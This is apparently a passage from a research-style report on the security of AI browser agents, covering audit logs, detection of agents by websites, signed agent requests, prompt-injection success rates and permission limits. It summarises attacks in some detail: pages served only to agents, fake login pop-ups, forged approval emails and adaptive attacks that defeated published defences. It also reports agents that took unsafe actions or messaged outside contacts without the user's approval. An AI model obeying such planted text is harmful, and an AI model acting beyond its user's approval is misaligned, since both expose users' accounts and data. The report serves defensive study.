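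An endpoint sensor on the user's device can't fully observe a cloud agent, which runs on the vendor's machines, although CrowdStrike calls the endpoint "the only enforcement point with complete execution visibility". CrowdStrike lists coverage of cloud systems as "coming soon". Guardian also uses hooks inside supported agents to inspect what passes through them. Like ADR, it relies on information from the agent because operating-system events don't reveal enough about the task.

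### Agent logs as evidence, and their cost to privacy

*FALC* (2026), a model for forensic work on AI systems, notes that an agent's records can be on the user's device, on the provider's server or on both. The records may include plans and reasoning that the user never saw. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) found that OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's computer, leaves a memory database and daily logs on disk.

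These records often lack details an investigator needs. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that replayed existing agent logs through a monitoring program. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. Without these details, an investigator couldn't match the agent's click to the drive's record of the share or tell whether the manager had approved it.

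Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write a record whenever information enters or leaves the model's context. Each record would include the time, the source of the information, any approval, and a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the previous record, so that later changes or deletions could be detected. The harness should write these records because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The agent should not be able to alter the stored records.

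Logs kept in ordinary files on a user's computer don't meet that standard. Elastic acknowledges that on macOS, the user can edit its hook log before the computer sends it to the server. An agent with command-line access normally runs with the user's permissions, so a deceived agent could probably edit the log too.

Better evidence also means more intrusive monitoring. A full log of the contract theft would contain the manager's request and whatever the agent saw while searching the drive. If the agent reads email, its log may include private messages from people who have never used an agent and don't know that a company is keeping copies.

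Uber collects prompts and reasoning and keeps them for 13 months. It removes passwords and keys where possible and lets only security staff see the records. Elastic doesn't collect prompts, model responses or file contents, and before the rollout it told employees what it would record. Elastic's approach is easier to justify to employees, but it leaves out the evidence that would best distinguish a share the user requested from one caused by planted text.

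Even a list of tool names can be revealing. Canale and Soulis point out that hourly reports add up to a timeline of when someone works with an agent. European data protection law requires employers to limit the data they collect to what is necessary. In France, employers must also tell employees about monitoring in advance and, in companies with at least 50 employees, consult the works council.

Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping only coded identifiers in the main log and putting the full text in an encrypted or restricted store. This limits who can read the text but doesn't reduce how much the company collects. They also suggest keeping any conversation that feeds the agent's long-term memory until that memory is deleted, which could conflict with a policy of deleting logs after a few months.

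## Can a website or service tell the agent from its user?

A website can often detect that software is operating the browser, mainly from how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse. In three studies from 2026, classifiers using this behaviour separated agents from people almost perfectly, though the test conditions made this easier than it would be on a busy site. But detecting an agent doesn't reveal whether it is following its user's instructions or an attacker's.

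### What a service can observe

Besides the session cookie, which is the same whoever is clicking, a service sees the network address each request came from.

Scripts on the page can record the timing of keystrokes, scrolling and mouse movement. They can also collect a browser fingerprint, a set of details such as screen size, installed fonts and time zone that may together single out one computer. A connection fingerprint comes from how the browser sets up encryption, such as the order in which it lists the methods it supports.

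| Signal | Agent in the user's own browser | Agent in the vendor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Session cookie | The user's usual cookie | A cookie from a separate login in the cloud browser |
| Network address | The user's home or office | Usually a data centre |
| Browser fingerprint | Usually the same as the user's | That of the vendor's machine |
| Connection fingerprint | Usually the same as the user's | That of the vendor's machine and software |
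| Typing, scrolling and mouse movement | Different | Different |

The two fingerprints describe the computer and browser more than the agent. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) found that ChatGPT Atlas's agent, Claude in Chrome and the open-source agent Browser Use all had the same browser fingerprint on the same Mac. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that the order of encryption methods split six agents into two groups, probably because of the hardware they ran on. If an agent works in the user's everyday browser, a website therefore has to rely mainly on behaviour to tell the two apart.

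### What gives agents away

The third study, *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026), examined only behaviour and a few browser settings. The table compares the three designs.

| | FP-Agent | Kang and colleagues | Choudhary and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Seven, with 1,000 runs each | Six, with 30 runs each | Claude with one automation tool, 1,025 sessions |
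| People | 56 students on their own computers | 30 people on one laptop | A public dataset of people solving CAPTCHAs |
| Other visitors | None | Three conventional web crawlers | 5,000 simulated bot samples |
| Tasks | Booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum | One visit to each of seven test pages | Ten web tasks, for the agent only |

In the FP-Agent study, the agents' pointers jumped straight to each click, while people's pointers moved across the page. Several agents pasted text or filled a field in one step. Three others typed, with an average gap of 1 to 10 milliseconds between keys. When the researchers told Claude to type instead of pasting, it left less than a millisecond between keys.

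The classifier achieved an F1 score of 0.82 using only browser fingerprints and 0.9994 using only behaviour. F1 combines the share of each group that the classifier found with the share of its labels that were correct, and a perfect score is 1.

Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their classifier identified every visitor correctly from behaviour alone, compared with 85.7% from request timing, 82.0% from request headers and 76.7% from connection fingerprints. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT looked almost identical at the network level, and the classifier never identified Gemini correctly from headers or connection fingerprints alone.

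The header results probably don't carry over to an agent in someone's everyday browser. Most of the agents' headers named a version of Chrome that runs without a visible window, which an ordinary user's browser headers wouldn't name.

Older detectors, which sort visitors into humans and bots, can mistake agents for humans. Choudhary and colleagues trained four such classifiers and tested them on the agent sessions. Three classified 30.0%, 34.5% and 39.1% of the sessions as human. The fourth classified none as human, but it relied on gaps in the recordings, such as missing scroll events, which the researchers consider a brittle basis for detection.

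When "agent" was added as a third category, three kinds of model detected every agent in all 30 runs. Part of that improvement must come from training on examples of the agent, which were absent from the first four classifiers' training data.

The classifiers had learned to recognise the software that operated the browser. Features meant to capture pauses during a model's reasoning were unnecessary. Detection still worked when the researchers disguised the agent's mouse movements, even with recordings of real people's movements. They expect that agents controlled through other kinds of software might escape detection, but didn't test any.

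### Why a real site would do worse

All three studies tested their classifiers on the same kinds of visitor and page used in training. When FP-Agent held back one of its three tasks for testing, the F1 score from behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser fingerprints brought it back up to between 0.93 and 0.97.

That recovery may not help with agents in users' own browsers. The students used their own computers and the agents used the laboratory's or the vendors', so the fingerprints also distinguished the two groups' machines. The researchers acknowledge that an agent and its user could share a machine in practice.

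Kang's 100% also has a weakness, because four of the six agents skipped the last page in every run and the classifier's behavioural data included which pages a visitor had reached. A real site couldn't count on that difference. All 30 people also used the same laptop, which could make them easier to recognise. Removing the details most likely to reveal the machine lowered the scores for connection fingerprints and headers, but the score for behaviour stayed at 1.

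In the third study, the agent filled in forms and read pages, whereas the people solved puzzles with a mouse. Choudhary and colleagues removed the features most closely tied to the task and still detected every agent. They say future work should use people doing the same tasks as the agents.

Detection speed also matters, because an agent can share a document in a few clicks and might finish a harmful action before the site recognises it. FP-Agent's scores levelled off after about one minute when it used both kinds of fingerprint, and after about three minutes when it used behaviour alone. Kang's combined classifier had an F1 score of only slightly more than 0.6 after three requests.

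The FP-Agent study also tested the free bot controls from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. The controls fully blocked only Manus, a cloud agent listed in Cloudflare's public directory of bots. The other six agents completed their tasks. Cloudflare blocked some requests from the vendors' servers, but this didn't stop Claude or Comet on the local computer. The study didn't test Cloudflare's paid products, so the result is only weak evidence about them.

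### What false alarms would mean at a large site

Suppose a site has 10 million sessions a day and agents account for 1% of them. A detector that catches all 100,000 agent sessions but also flags 1% of human sessions will raise 99,000 false alarms a day, so about half the sessions it flags will be human.

The studies are too small to rule out an error rate that high. FP-Agent's combined classifier made no mistakes on a test set that included about 109 human runs. At the 95% confidence level, that is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 2.7%. For Kang's 30 people, the limit is about 9.5%. Both calculations assume that the people tested resemble the site's visitors.

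Choudhary's three-category models labelled no human sessions as agents, but they labelled 0.7% to 1.5% of them as bots. On the imaginary site, that would be roughly 70,000 to 150,000 sessions a day. Choudhary's search for simple detectors also produced one that caught every agent by labelling every visitor an agent, so a high detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

Detectors would probably mistake some groups of people for agents more often than others. A password manager fills in a form instantly, and someone who uses a screen reader may never move the mouse. A study of undergraduates booking a pretend flight is unlikely to represent these users well. Being asked for an extra login code would be a nuisance for them, but having a bank account blocked could be serious.

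Behavioural detection also affects everyone's privacy, because the site has to record people's behaviour to tell them from agents. Kang and colleagues cite research in which a minute of browsing behaviour removed 78% to 85% of a user's anonymity.

### Agents that identify themselves

If an agent identifies itself, the site doesn't have to guess. The traditional way to do this is the User-Agent header, a line of text naming the browser or program, but any program can copy another program's header. Sites also keep lists of network addresses that agents use, but these lists become outdated as cloud companies reassign the addresses.

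Web Bot Auth, a newer protocol, identifies agents by digital signature. The agent's operator keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address. The agent signs its requests with the private key and includes that address in them. The site fetches the public key, checks the signature and its expiry time, and can then log, limit or block the agent under its own rules.

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the draft standard, which a working group of the IETF, an internet standards body, adopted in September. The draft makes signing voluntary and states that a valid signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request.

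Support for signed requests was growing but incomplete in late 2026. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare checks signatures across its network and that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore sign their requests. Google signs only some of its agent's requests and advises sites to keep relying mainly on network addresses. Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around October 12 (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*), but few carried a signature by the end of the month.

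Agents on the user's computer are less likely to sign their requests. FP-Agent lists Atlas, Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern as not taking part in Web Bot Auth. When such an agent clicks a button, the browser sends its normal request with the user's cookie. To sign that request, the vendor would need either to change how the browser sends requests and keep a signing key on the user's computer, where someone might extract it, or to have its servers sign each request. Vendors also have a commercial reason not to sign, because some sites block agents.

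In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) warns that an agent in a customer's ordinary session may be indistinguishable from the customer. This is accurate for a service that collects only cookies and network addresses, but too strong for one that also records behaviour.

Even a signed request may not identify the user. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* describes Cloudflare's comparison to an assistant who runs errands for four clients. If one client tries to guess a bank password through the assistant, the bank can only ban the assistant, which also locks out the other three. One remedy, described in Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026), is a Hashed User ID, a coded identifier that lets a site act against one account behind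 a shared agent.

In November 2026, Cloudflare and the identity company Tools for Humanity proposed a broader framework called Trusted Agent Delegation, which would combine several levels of user identification with reputation records. The companies were still forming a working group when they announced it.

### Why recognising an agent doesn't reveal a hijacking

Like endpoint software, a service has difficulty telling whether the user wanted a document shared. Suppose the purchasing manager's agent shares the supply contract with a lawyer on Monday, as asked, and with a competitor on Tuesday because of a planted comment. A perfect agent detector would detect the agent on both days, and if the agent signs its requests, both signatures would be valid.

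Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that the web's new identity systems can show a site who is making a request but not whether to allow it. None of the three detection studies included hijacked agents, so they offer no evidence that hijacking changes how an agent types or clicks. The order of an agent's actions may provide clues, such as a sudden move from comparing prices to sharing files, but users also change their minds halfway through a task.

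The drive could block all agents. That would stop the theft on Tuesday, but it would also stop the work the manager wanted on Monday and give vendors another reason not to identify their agents. A less drastic policy would let agents read files but apply stricter rules to sharing them.

The recipient is the most useful difference between the two days. The drive may have records showing that the lawyer has received files before and the competitor hasn't, and it can use them without determining whether a person or an agent clicked. Loosemore similarly recommends limits on what can be done, such as spending caps and a way to undo the action, because some agents won't identify themselves. A new recipient doesn't prove an attack, though, since the manager may have just hired the lawyer.

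### What an audit log would need to record

The drive's audit log normally records the share under the manager's name, whoever or whatever clicked. To attribute the action more precisely, the log would also need:

- whether an agent made the request, and which product it was
- how the service knew this, whether from a verified signature, an unverified claim or a behavioural score
- an identifier for the user behind the agent, if many people share it
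- what the user had allowed the agent to do, and until when
- any confirmation the user gave, and how they gave it
- a reference number that matches the entry to the agent's own log

A behavioural score can be wrong, so it needs a separate label. An investigator who saw only the word "agent" might clear an employee who had deliberately shared a file, or blame software that wasn't running.

A signature also may not prove what the agent asked the site to do. The draft standard requires it to cover the site's domain but not the particular page or the contents of the request. Someone who observed a signed request could therefore reuse its signature for a different request to the same site until it expired. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute. A service that wants evidence of a particular action, such as a share, should require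 a signature that also covers the method, the address and a digest of the request's contents.

Some services can already tell apart agents that have their own credentials. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, introduced a preview that gives each agent a verifiable identity, even when agents share one set of permissions. Its CloudTrail log can then attribute actions to each agent, according to Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents*. This doesn't help with an agent in the manager's browser, which uses the manager's session and has no separate identity.

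Even a log with every item on the list wouldn't show that a planted comment had caused the share, because the drive never receives the page where the agent read the comment. Investigators could at least use the reference number to find the matching entry in the agent's own log and check what the agent had read shortly before.

### Showing agents a different page

A malicious site can use the same detection methods to choose its victims. SPLX's demonstration with AI crawlers, described earlier, used this idea. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes an attack in which a site serves planted instructions to agents and a harmless page to people and security scanners.

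Zychlinski tested this with an internal website that displayed software documentation. When the server recognised the coding agent Cursor, it replaced the documentation with a false login request that asked for a secret key stored on the user's computer. The attack succeeded with all three models tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The paper doesn't report how many times each model ran, and the models date from 2025. Cursor could also use a command line, so the test doesn't show how often a browser agent would disclose information from a logged-in account.

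An attacker can tolerate more errors in detecting agents than a bank can. If a malicious site fails to recognize half the agents that visit, the other half still see the planted text. If it mistakes a person for an agent, that person may see an odd page and leave, although too many such mistakes could expose the attack.

Zychlinski suggests making agents look more like ordinary visitors, which would make this targeting harder. But it would also make agents harder for honest services to recognise, which conflicts with the aim of Web Bot Auth. A Web Bot Auth signature identifies the agent to every site that receives it, including a malicious one. Security companies could instead send test agents to suspicious sites and compare what they receive with what a person sees. Investigating an attack would require the agent's log to include a copy of the page the agent received, because the investigator's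 browser may get the harmless version.

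## How often do planted instructions work, and can models learn to resist them?

In published tests, planted instructions work from 0% to more than 90% of the time. The rate depends on the model, the software around it and how hard the attacker tries. Models have become much more resistant since 2025, but attackers who study a particular defence and keep revising their text have beaten most of the defences tested this way.

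### Why a model can mistake a page for its user

The vendor's rules, the user's request and the text of a web page all reach the model in a single sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on securing AI agents in healthcare, concludes that prompt injection is a structural feature of such systems, not a fixable bug.

Databases once had a similar problem, because programs pasted what a visitor typed into the commands they sent. Programmers solved it by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never reads the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation, so the harness's labels help only if the model follows them.

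### How developers make models more resistant

Developers train models to rank the sources of their instructions. The vendor's rules come first and the user's request second, while web pages and tool results should have no authority. OpenAI calls this ranking the instruction hierarchy. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks on the hierarchy and 97.13% of indirect ones. The indirect figure matters more for an agent that reads strangers' text, and it means 2.87% of those attacks worked.

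In adversarial training, a model learns from example attacks to carry on with the user's task. Meta SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model, learned from pairs of answers in which the preferred answer ignored the planted text and the other followed it.

Classifiers are separate models that check the agent's inputs or actions. One may scan incoming pages for text that looks like an attack, and another may review what the agent is about to do. Anthropic's "auto mode" does both, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft combines a classifier with spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model treats it differently.

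### How to read an attack success rate

Published success rates for planted instructions against Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, range from 1.4% to 63%. Anthropic tested the model in a browser against an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. Of all the attacks the model encountered, 8.0% succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. In a different benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, but an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded at least once 63% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

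Some of that difference comes from what the testers counted. Anthropic's percentage is a share of attacks, so an attacker who succeeded once in 100 attempts would count as a 1% success rate in that environment. Gray Swan's percentage at 100 attempts would count the same attacker as a success. Gray Swan's measure is probably more relevant to users, because a single successful attack can harm them.

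How often planted instructions work also depends on whether the attacker adapts. A static test replays a fixed collection of attacks, which the developer may have used to train the model, while an adaptive attacker sees how the model responds and revises the planted text.

Testers may also count partial success. WASP, a 2025 benchmark for web agents, found that agents began to follow planted instructions in 16% to 86% of cases but completed the attacker's whole goal much less often. Some of those attacks failed because the agent lacked the skill to finish them, so a more capable model would complete more of them even if it were no more likely to follow planted instructions.

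Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Matters*, separate clumsiness from resistance by giving the agent a harmless version of each task. If the agent avoids the unsafe action but can't complete the harmless version either, they call the result a capability failure and leave it out:

attack success rate = successful attacks / (all attack tasks − capability failures)

Suppose an attacker succeeds in 20 of 100 tasks, the agent resists in 50, and the agent is unable to do the other 30. The simple success rate is 20%, but the corrected rate, which excludes those 30 tasks, is 20/70, or about 29%.

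Safeguards can affect how often planted instructions work more than the choice of model does. Attack success rates for four Claude models ranged from 8.0% to 13.8% without Anthropic's improved browser safeguards and from 1.4% to 2.4% with them. A company that buys access to a model and builds its own agent may not get those safeguards.

### What a 1% success rate means over many attacks

If each attack succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of n attacks succeeds is:

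1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 100, the chance that all the attacks fail is 0.99^100, or about 36.6%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 63.4%.

Here n is the number of attacks the agent reads, which for most users is far smaller than the number of pages it reads. The formula also assumes that the attacks are independent, meaning that one attack's failure doesn't change the next one's chance of success. We can check this assumption against the published results in the table, which include a test of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, reported by the technology news site VentureBeat, and Gray Swan's later test of Claude Opus 5.

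| Model | Success at one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula's prediction | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates success each time, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack works 5% of the time in one-fifth of situations and never works in the rest. The average success rate is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds in a randomly chosen situation is only about 20%, because more attempts don't help in the other four-fifths.

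Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Someone who learns from each failure may do better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, and text that works on one agent will often work on others running the same model. If a million users' agents each read one attack with a 1% success rate, we should expect about 10,000 successes on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. The actual number could be far higher or lower if the agents tend to fail together.

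### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have measured

When Anthropic previewed its Chrome extension in August 2025, it reported that safeguards had reduced the success rate of planted instructions from 23.6% to 11.2%. Opus 4.5, released a few months later, had a rate of 1.4% with improved safeguards. Most of this improvement came from the safeguards. The original safeguards reduced Opus 4.5's rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved ones also reduced the older Sonnet 4's rate from 13.8% to 2.0%.

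Anthropic tested Opus 5, released in 2026, in 129 browser scenarios. The Space Lab reports a 3.70% success rate for planted instructions against the model with extended thinking, and no successes with auto mode on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports no successes, but notes that this result applies to Anthropic's own software.

Zero successes in 129 scenarios would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks. They aren't a random sample, since Anthropic chose them and real attackers will look for whatever it left out.

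These figures don't form a single trend either. VentureBeat reported that attackers hijacked the browser agent 31% of the time with Opus 4.8, before safeguards engaged. That is several times the rate for the older Opus 4.5, but a harder test or a different way of counting seems more likely to explain the gap than a much worse model. Gray Swan's benchmark is a fairer comparison because the models faced the same 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. With 15 attempts, the attacker succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.0% against Opus 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

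OpenAI has published less detail. According to VentureBeat's comparison of safety documents, GPT-5.5's document gave a single score for known attacks delivered through connected apps, with no browser test and no results for repeated attempts. GPT-6 Sol's 97.13% is also hard to apply to a logged-in browser, because it measures how well the model follows the instruction hierarchy, not how often an attacker could get the agent to complete an action in someone's account.

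According to the same comparison, Google published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models. PromptArmor, which sells AI security, says in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark is the only one known to have produced successful attacks on Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, the model resisted the attacks in other benchmarks, but PromptArmor has an interest in presenting its own test as the hardest.

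### LoginTrap and unnecessary logins

A planted instruction doesn't have to look hostile. *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies pages that persuade an agent to log in before continuing a task that needs no login. The attacker controls a copy of a real page and a fake login form, but doesn't know the user's task, the model or the harness.

The researchers copied 80 web pages and paired them with 1,175 ordinary tasks, such as searching for information. They added a pop-up to each page that gave a reason to log in, tailored to the page's subject. A program wrote candidate reasons, tried them on two test models and revised the ones that failed. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked through and entered personal information, all of which was synthetic.

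In tests with GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the open-source agent Browser Use opened a false login page in 93% of runs and entered information in 86%. Every page succeeded against each model at least once within nine attempts. When GPT-4o ran in other agent software, the attacks succeeded 79% of the time on average.

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 most consistently finished the form once they had opened it. Guo and colleagues suggest that an agent's persistence can help the attacker, because the agent treats the login as one more step in its task. Defences in the user's instructions, the system prompt and action supervision reduced the leaks but didn't eliminate them.

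The 86% rate probably overstates the danger from current products, because the models tested were mostly older and the researchers put the personal information in the agent's instructions. An agent can't type a password it has never seen, but it could still enter an address, an account number or anything else it has read in a logged-in session.

### How much the harness contributes

Wu and colleagues tested six open-source harnesses with seven models on 505 attack tasks, which covered planted instructions, deceptive page design and harmful requests from the user. With GPT-4o, the agent resisted 83.79% of attacks in the Agent-E harness but only 42.89% in Skyvern 2.0. Those figures include the harmful user requests, which are a different threat. For planted instructions alone, the average success rate across the seven models still ranged from 8.04% in Skyvern 1.0 to 49.44% in SeeAct.

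Agent-E passes the model only the parts of the page that seem relevant to the task. When researchers made it pass the whole page, the share of web attacks it stopped at that stage fell from 56.94% to 50.70%. Reminding the model of the user's goal helped more. Agent-E divides its work between several model roles, and its planner was working from another role's summary, which could already contain the attacker's request. Giving the planner the user's original words raised the share of remaining attacks it stopped from 19.35% to 43.59%. Each test used 100 web attacks and GPT-4o, so the effects may differ in size with newer models.

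Agent-E could also do the underlying task less often, in 61.33% of cases compared with 85.25% for Skyvern 2.0. The security score excludes capability failures, so this gap doesn't directly inflate Agent-E's score, but a user might still reject the safer harness because it completes less work.

Some agents took unsafe actions without any planted text. In one example, a page for choosing courses contained a field for a credit card number, and the agent could treat the field as part of the task. In the prompt injection tests, planted text made almost no difference to SeeAct, which took the unsafe action in 50.00% of cases without it and 49.37% with it.

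The two commercial agents resisted planted instructions better than most of the open-source ones, but less well than vendors' own figures might suggest. The instructions succeeded in 14.29% of tests with Google's Gemini Computer Use and 16.67% with Anthropic's Claude Computer Use. The Claude agent ran Haiku 4.5. In Anthropic's own browser test, the attack success rates for that model were 12.0% without safeguards and 2.4% with improved safeguards. The attacks were different, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that Anthropic's figure for its browser extension is a poor guide to how well the same model resists attacks in another product.

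### What happens when the attacker adapts

Many of the defences described above looked strong until someone designed attacks specifically for them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. Some of the researchers were from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so they are unlikely to have exaggerated the weakness of model-level defences for commercial reasons.

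In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed some text, tried it on the defended model, scored the result and used the score to write the next version. The table gives the results for several defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
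| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use classifiers to detect attacks | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a classifier to detect attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's task and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign. A low rate in such tests can mean little more than that the defence works against attacks its developers have already seen.

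More than 500 people also took part in an online attack competition. On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every scenario. This comparison slightly favors the humans, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded. But vendors face the same situation, since many people can attack their product and only one has to succeed.

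Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and in the classifier tests the attack program could see the classifier's confidence score. Someone attacking a stranger's browser agent normally gets much less feedback. Even an attacker who rehearses on their own copy of the product, as Zenity did, won't usually see internal scores. The study dates from October 2025, so it doesn't show that an adaptive attacker would beat Opus 5 with auto mode, but it is a reason to doubt any defence that hasn't been tested against adaptive attacks.

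### Does the problem have no complete solution?

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that better separation of instructions from data would still leave a problem, because many attacks depend on a false claim, such as an email stating that the user has already approved a payment. An agent that ignores all such claims will also ignore genuine approvals.

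The proof compares two situations. Suppose the purchasing manager's agent finds an email thread in which the manager appears to have approved sending the supply contract to an outside reviewer. In the first situation, the manager wrote the approval, and in the second, a competitor forged it. The proof assumes that sharing the contract is right in the first case and wrong in the second, that the attacker can produce the forgery without contradicting anything the agent has verified, and that the agent sees the same information in both cases.

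The agent must then share the contract with the same probability, p, in both situations. Its chance of carrying out the attack is p, and its chance of blocking the genuine request is 1 − p. These add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. Better training can change p but can't reduce both errors at once.

The same reasoning applies to a human assistant with the same information. The reasoning doesn't require the agent to treat both errors as equally bad. A company that would accept many blocked requests to avoid one leaked contract could set p close to zero for sharing files and higher for confirming meetings.

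Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that two such situations exist for every agent. For example, if the agent can check the manager's sent mail or ask the manager, the genuine and forged approvals no longer look the same, and the proof doesn't apply. The "always" in the title therefore depends on an unproven prediction that autonomous agents will keep meeting claims they can't check, which seems plausible for an agent handling a busy inbox.

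Their experiments show how badly agents can do when they can't check whether the user approved an action. An email assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6 could send mail when appropriate, but the user had asked only for other tasks, such as a summary. Ordinary emails with a false claim of approval got it to send a message in 0.67% of cases. An attacking model then revised the emails, trying up to 15 versions in each of three separate runs per scenario, and succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. Most often, it invented an earlier message from the user. The best emails also worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases.

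The attacker knew the assistant's system prompt, which told the assistant to act without asking the user. A product that required confirmation before sending mail would be harder to attack this way. In a separate test with no attacker, some agents answered an outside contact without the user's approval. When the user said that outside messages needed approval, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stopped entirely, and GPT-5.2's rate fell from 65% to 12%.

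Existing defences did poorly against emails that falsely claimed approval. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard classifier could barely distinguish these emails from otherwise identical ones without the claim, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. Meta SecAlign, a Llama model trained against obvious attacks, sent unauthorised replies to 88.2% of the emails claiming approval, compared with 54.0% for the original Llama. Such training can therefore leave a model worse at judging what its user has permitted.

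False data that contains neither an instruction nor a claim of approval can also steer an agent. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used this kind of attack to make Claude in Chrome click where the attacker chose. A model trained to ignore every instruction on a page would still need some of the page's data to do its work.

### Can vendors make attacks too costly?

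In its December 2025 post on hardening Atlas, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering, which will probably never disappear, and said it aimed to make attacks harder and more expensive.

OpenAI trained a model to attack its browser agent in order to find attacks before criminals did. The attacking model tested its text in a simulation and revised it based on how the agent reasoned and acted. OpenAI then trained the agent against the successful attacks and repeated the process. This partly answers Nasr and colleagues' criticism, because the attacks change as the defence improves. They note that in image recognition, only training that keeps searching for new attacks has produced meaningful resistance, and only to the kinds of attack included in the search. An automated attacker may also miss attacks that people would think of.

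Lower success rates still reduce what an attacker can expect to gain. If 1,000 agents read a planted comment, the attacker gets about 236 victims at a success rate of 23.6% and 14 at 1.4%. Fourteen may be enough for a thief who will take any victim, but the competitor who wants one supply contract has only a 1.4% chance of success. Each failed attempt also gives the vendor an example to train on, and a successful text may stop working after the next update.

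The case for model-level defence is strongest for attacks that resemble those in training, and weaker for requests that look like ordinary work, such as the access approvals that undefended agents granted in all 73 runs of Hossen's study. An agent's access may also matter more than a low failure rate. An agent that fails 1% of the time but can open a company's entire cloud drive can do more harm than one that fails 10% of the time but can open only one folder.

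## How can an agent's permissions be limited?

Users can limit an agent's permissions by keeping it out of accounts it doesn't need. Browsers and websites can limit them further by refusing requests that the user's task doesn't call for. The aim, which security engineers call least privilege, is to keep even a deceived agent from doing more than the task needs. These limits can hold when the model makes a mistake, but they make the agent less useful or require work by websites.

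### Keeping the agent out of accounts

The simplest limit is to run the agent logged out, an option ChatGPT Atlas offered. A purchasing manager's agent can compare public price lists this way. A comment planted on one of those pages could still distort the comparison, but it couldn't lead the agent to a supply contract in the manager's cloud drive. However, the agent can't see prices the supplier shows only to customers, or place an order. Running logged out also doesn't protect information the manager typed into the task or the assistant stored in its memory.

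A separate browser profile keeps its own cookies, so the manager could create one for the agent and sign in only to the supplier's site, which would again keep the contract out of the agent's reach. This works less well with accounts that cover many services. Signing in to Google for one shared document usually gives the agent access to the user's email and calendar too, and an agent that can read email may be able to collect login codes for other sites. The profile also protects less each time the user adds another login.

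If the agent needs the drive itself, the manager could give it a separate account and share one folder with that account. The drive enforces the limit whatever the model does, and logs the agent's actions under the agent's account name instead of the manager's. But someone has to set up the account and share each folder, and many consumer services have no equivalent. A bank, for instance, may not let a customer create a second login that can only view one account.

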